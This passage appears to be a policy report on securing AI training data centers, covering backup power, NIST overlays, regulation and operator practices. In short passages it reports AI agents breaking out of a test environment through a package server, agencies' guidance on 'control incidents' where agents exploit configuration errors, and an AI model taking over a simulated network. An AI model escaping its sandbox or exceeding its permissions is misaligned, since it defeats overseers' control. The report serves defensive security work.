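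In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file reliability standards for large computing sites by December 31. Under NERC's draft criteria, the obligations would apply to sites with grid connections as small as 20 megawatts. Texas's own rules on how sites must stay connected through a grid disturbance took effect on August 1. Savalia acknowledges that staying connected lets the disturbance reach further into the building.

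The accidents show that one fault can cause a mass disconnection of data centers, and an attacker could try to cause repeated faults near a cluster of them. An attacker could also try to send false commands to backup systems at many sites, which might be easier where sites share designs and suppliers. No published test or known incident has shown either attack on data centers, and the grid absorbed the loss of 3.8 gigawatts of demand, about 3% of PJM's total at the time. The evidence that an attacker could black out a region this way is therefore weak, but that could change as sites grow, since NERC expects the losses to get larger.

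### N, N+1 and 2N

Engineers describe backup power by how much equipment a site has beyond what it needs. N is just enough equipment to carry the full load, and N+1 adds one spare unit. 2N means two separate systems, each able to carry the full load alone, so the site can keep running if a whole switchboard fails or while one system is down for repairs.

Suppose a site needs 10 generators, and each has a 2% chance of failing to start. With exactly 10, the chance that at least one fails is

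1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With 11 units, the site falls short only if two or more fail, which has about a 2% chance of happening. This figure assumes independent failures, but an attacker could stop all 11 through a flaw in a shared controller. A 2N site has the same weakness if both of its systems come from one manufacturer.

Ji and colleagues describe 2N as typical of the largest data centers, but some AI companies now use less redundancy. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the GPUs at its Atlanta site would run without on-site generators, UPS systems or double power feeds. It argued that the local grid is reliable enough to provide 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9% availability, and that leaving out this equipment would save customers money and let the company open the site sooner. The site has energy storage to smooth power swings. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Meta was putting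 clusters in tent-like buildings without diesel generators.

The case for not backing up the whole site is strong if outages are rare and the main load is training, because a job can resume from its last checkpoint. An availability of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. For 100,000 GPUs at $3 an hour, the lost time is worth roughly $260,000, far less than the price of backup equipment for the whole site.

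Availability figures understate the effect of short dips, though. Server power supplies typically store enough energy for only 10 to 20 milliseconds, so each of the 2024 dips could have crashed a cluster that had no UPS or in-rack batteries. The six dips add up to about a third of a second of outage, but the cluster might need many minutes to restart. Grid statistics also describe accidents, whereas an attacker can cut the power repeatedly or time the cut to hide a break-in.

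Microsoft's reasoning also doesn't apply to everything in the building. Customers notice immediately when a model stops answering requests. Door locks, cameras and security logs need backup power regardless of how the GPUs get theirs, and so do the coolant pumps if the GPUs can keep running without the grid.

### The gap in NIST's draft

Operators have little official guidance that covers these problems together. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft left power and cooling to a separate effort, which has begun. NIST (2026) held a workshop on July 22 and 23, and its program lists a talk by Tomlinson on a security framework for AI data centers, a discussion group on facilities and operational technology (OT), and a session on secure OT and construction. The program mentions neither a draft of the OT guidance nor a publication date.

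One talk in that session was about AI agents that would manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. Such a system could save power, but it would also connect the cooling controls to software that an intruder might reach from the cluster. For now, operators can follow NIST's general 2023 guide to OT security. It covers building automation, but not the synchronized power swings of a training job or the few seconds before liquid-cooled hardware overheats when cooling fails.

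## What the standards require and what operators have adopted

Most guidance on protecting GPU clusters, such as NIST's guide to operational technology, is voluntary, though laws and contracts make some of it binding. A capable attacker can still steal a model from an operator that meets every written requirement.

### Compliance and security

An auditor can check whether a system complies with a standard by comparing it with a list of written requirements. Checking whether the system is secure against a given attacker requires someone to attack it or work out how an attacker would.

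A cluster can comply with the standards and still be open to attack from inside its own network. NIST's general catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, calls for protecting data as it crosses a network. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that adapts the catalogue to supercomputers, says that encrypting traffic inside the machine may not yet be practical and allows other protections instead, such as a private network with no route to the outside. Building and documenting such a network may satisfy an auditor, but an intruder who takes over one node is already on it and can try the RDMA attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2021.

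A cluster that runs only signed programs may resist malicious software very well and still fail a rule that requires regular virus scans of all stored files. The draft overlay lets operators adjust the scanning rule, because scanning a very large file system is often infeasible and slows the storage.

An audit also describes a system on one day. Guo and Tomlinson point out that AI data centers change too often for such snapshots, because developers keep updating models and moving data. An audit in March would not reveal a configuration error made in June.

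Lee describes a certification scheme from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) that sorts data centers into four tiers by their power, cooling, cabling, redundancy and physical security. A site in the top tier is very likely to keep running, but the rating does not show whether someone has altered its servers' firmware.

### How an overlay works

SP 800-53 covers every kind of organization, so no single system needs all of its controls. A companion document sorts them into three baselines, for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts one baseline to a particular kind of system, and can add or relax controls or explain how to apply them.

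The supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234, starts from the moderate baseline. The 2025 draft took 287 controls from it and added one that limits how many sessions a user may have open at once. The final version, published in May (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), tailors 60 controls and leaves roughly four in five unchanged.

The baseline requires emergency power, but the draft overlay lets an operator drop it for the computing zone, because an interrupted job can restart. The overlay also lets the operator inspect a copy of the traffic, while the original passes freely, if a firewall would slow large transfers. This can reveal an attack but can't block it.

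Controls tailored to one kind of machine may be wrong for another. The draft overlay accepts that full backups may cost too much, partly because a supercomputer's intermediate results change often and have little value in themselves. That is reasonable for a weather simulation, but in AI training the intermediate results include checkpoints, each of which is a usable copy of the model. The overlay does tell sites to prioritize critical project data, but an AI developer has to recognize that checkpoints belong in that category.

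The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high baseline for AI training, whereas SP 800-234 starts from the moderate one. Neither baseline corresponds to a RAND security level, because RAND's levels are based on the attacker a system should withstand, while the baselines are based on the harm a failure would cause.

### The main documents

NIST has not finished a standard for AI data centers. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, analyzes threats and suggests remedies but does not list controls an auditor could check. It states in its conclusion that AI data centers lack established security standards and best practices of their own. Public comments closed on September 25, and no later version had appeared by early December.

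NIST also plans five control overlays for AI systems, covering chatbots, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant to training clusters. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that the project changed its name in October, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". More than a year after the concept paper of August 2025, the project had released only an annotated outline for predictive models. A related document on managing AI's cybersecurity risks in general reached the preliminary draft stage last December (NIST, 2025).

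The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of single-owner clusters that train leading models. Besides SP 800-53, it examined the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of audit report for service companies. It found that none was designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply. Developers therefore either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data center or invent their own controls, which outsiders can't easily compare with other developers' controls.

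Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as an overlay on SP 800-53. They reasoned that high-security organizations already use that catalogue and an overlay makes the additional requirements easy to see. A company that met all of the draft's requirements would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions of the draft are meant to map those controls in detail.

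| Document | What it covers | Attacker it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234 | Scientific supercomputers | None specified; it starts from the moderate baseline | Final since May 2026; voluntary guidance |
| SP 800-239 | The computing environment of AI data centers | Criminals, industrial spies, insiders and states | First draft; voluntary |
| NIST's AI overlays | Five ways of using or developing AI | Not yet settled | Concept paper and one outline |
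| Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis | Single-owner training clusters | Capable states and sophisticated insiders | Research report of February 2026; no legal force |
| SL5 draft | Developers' networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Version 0.1; voluntary |

The newest government guidance on incidents is a set of ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA on October 16. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend using each test environment only once, routing its traffic through a monitored gateway, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors. They also advise developers to assess the risks before a training run starts and to be able to stop an agent quickly.

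The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. The OpenAI agents that broke out through a package server would probably qualify. Actions an agent takes because of an attacker's hidden instructions would not count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for a broader vocabulary that also covers stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints. The October definition excludes theft by human intruders, though ordinary incident procedures still apply.

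### What is binding, and on whom

US federal agencies have the clearest obligations. According to MITRE, they generally follow NIST's risk management process, which uses the controls in SP 800-53. Private companies take on similar duties when they sell to the government. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracts and FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, require SP 800-53 controls. The firm expects that SP 800-239, once final, could enter contracts the same way.

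The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also directs the Department of Defense to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to apply them through contracts. Developers without defense contracts have no duty under the act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so companies that promise less can comply more easily. Theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

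The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, and it allows alternatives that achieve the same aim. A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

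The UK has focused on data centers rather than models, and classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents quickly. Almost any large GPU cluster exceeds those thresholds, but the bill's general duty does not mention weights, accelerators or fabrics.

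Sources disagree on whether the United States has designated data centers as critical infrastructure. Lee writes that NSM-22, a 2024 presidential memorandum, did so. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) states that they have no such designation, so no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. The second account is closer to the text of the memorandum, which lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors but no separate sector for data centers.

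Laws on personal data also bind many operators. Guo and Tomlinson mention European and Californian privacy law and the US rules on medical records. These laws can require strict protection for part of a training set but none for the finished model's weights.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that these systems work less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. SB 53 has penalties, but it lets companies write their own requirements and does not require an outside audit. The EU has a regulator and larger fines, but its requirement for "adequate" protection leaves much to interpretation.

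They also compared four options for AI:

| Option | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on the case studies, interviews and earlier literature, but they reflect a real difficulty with voluntary programs. Companies may stay out if the requirements are strict, but joining proves little if they are lenient.

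### What operators have adopted

Nobody has published a representative survey of security in GPU clusters. The available evidence comes from several kinds of sources, each with different gaps.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' statements | Anthropic announced over 100 measures to protect weights, including limits on outgoing data | The announcement gave no rates and no results of outside tests |
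| Tests by customers | SemiAnalysis tested 25 GPU rental companies and described two with badly configured InfiniBand | Testers see what a customer sees, and can't enter a laboratory's private cluster |
| Surveys | 84% of respondents to an IDC survey had difficulty validating attestations | An industry group that promotes the technology took part; difficulty is not the same as failure |
| Internet scans | Researchers counted more than 230,000 reachable Ray servers | The count includes decoys and misses every machine that isn't exposed |
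| Scans of internal networks | An attacker could easily enter about one in three management processors | The figure covers one security company's customers, in all industries |

These sources are biased in different directions. Developers choose which measures to announce, so their statements probably make their security look better than it is. Internet scans find only machines that someone left exposed, so they can't show how common good practice is. Together, these sources are strong evidence that many operators neglect basic precautions, but weak evidence about the few companies with the most valuable models, whose clusters outsiders can't scan or rent.

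The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach SL5, and predicts that, without a change of course, AI systems will be automating AI research before any developer reaches it. The institute runs the project that produced the SL5 draft, so it has an interest in showing that the work is needed. But security staff from several leading developers took part, which makes it better informed than most outsiders.

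Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities* and concluded that the field had yet to adopt systematic security practices. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the participants ranked specifications for such testing second among the most cost-effective priorities. RAND told the independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to look for its effects. The ranking is still best read as informed opinion from a small group.

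### Why modernization is slow

Lost performance is the most obvious explanation. Confidential computing, for example, slowed training on one eight-GPU server by at least 10%. If a run on 100,000 GPUs takes 10% longer, at $3 per GPU-hour, each day of the original schedule costs an extra

0.1 × 100,000 × 24 × $3 = $720,000

Investigating an attack can be expensive for the same reason. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about when to isolate machines or restore an older checkpoint. These costs help explain why operators leave fabrics unencrypted, but not why they leave management processors without passwords, since a password doesn't slow training.

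Haste better explains such basic mistakes. Guo and Tomlinson write that operators often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. A team that must bring thousands of servers into use within weeks may leave the default settings in place. One of the rental companies with a badly configured fabric told its testers that it had rushed to supply the machines. A shortage of staff has a similar effect. Gekker and colleagues found that cost, integration work and limited organizational capacity can delay the adoption of existing fixes.

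Hardware protections take longer because they depend on a few suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that accelerator makers need years to develop security features, so a company that wants new ones by 2028 has to negotiate for them now, even though suppliers can sell every chip they make without those features. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which an adversary could tamper with or withhold. It recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production elsewhere.

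The ranking by Gekker and colleagues shows the same difference between quick and slow measures. Participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, but it is not among the six most cost-effective priorities. Those six are mostly guides, plans and ways of sharing information, which need no new chips.

Responsibility is also often unclear. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers. The tenant wants its data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from both. Suppose a developer rents servers to offer its model to a bank, and researchers disclose a flaw in the servers' management processors. The flaw puts the developer's weights and the bank's records at risk, but only the operator can install the update, and neither company can see whether the operator has installed it.

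A contract could settle who must install the update, how soon, and whom to tell. According to Wiley Rein, SP 800-239 treats security as shared among the three parties but emphasizes the operator's duties more. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported in November that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on reporting incidents. Divided responsibility explains delays in rented clusters much better than in clusters whose owner also trains the models.

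Better contracts and more staff could fix weak passwords and late updates within months. But encrypting a network fabric without a large loss of speed needs new equipment, and protection inside the accelerator needs a new generation of chips.

### Would the existing standards be enough?

Some organizations think operators mainly need to apply existing standards. In a submission to the US government, IFP (2025), a policy institute, proposed that companies seeking federal help with the most advanced AI infrastructure be required to meet adapted versions of these standards. It named FedRAMP's High level and the top level of CMMC, the Defense Department's security certification for contractors. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* argues for combining existing security standards with quality standards, which aim at reliable and consistent work, across computing, facilities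 and suppliers. TIA develops standards, so it benefits if operators adopt them, but it accepts that no single standard covers every situation.

Past break-ins support this view. Intruders entered Ray clusters that required no login and used compromised SSH credentials to get into supercomputers. SP 800-53 already covers authentication, network boundaries and updates, so an operator that applied it thoroughly would have stopped many of these attacks. Waiting for an AI-specific standard would not have justified failing to apply it.

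RAND's proposal for secure inference centers supports it in part, since it needs only proven technology, but such centers would suit few uses.

Established practices appear less effective against more capable attackers. Researchers have bypassed error-correcting memory, the recommended defense against Rowhammer, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network despite its many established protections. However, that network lacked the latest updates, so it didn't fully meet the standards.

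The two sides both start from existing standards and differ mainly over which attacker to plan for. IFP would adapt those standards before requiring them, and both the Foundation for American Innovation and the SL5 draft build on SP 800-53. The current catalogue gives a company most of what it needs against ordinary criminals, but not against a determined state. A company that expects a state attacker still has no reason to wait before starting. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests applying the high baseline now and recording each place where the fabric or the management network needs a different control.
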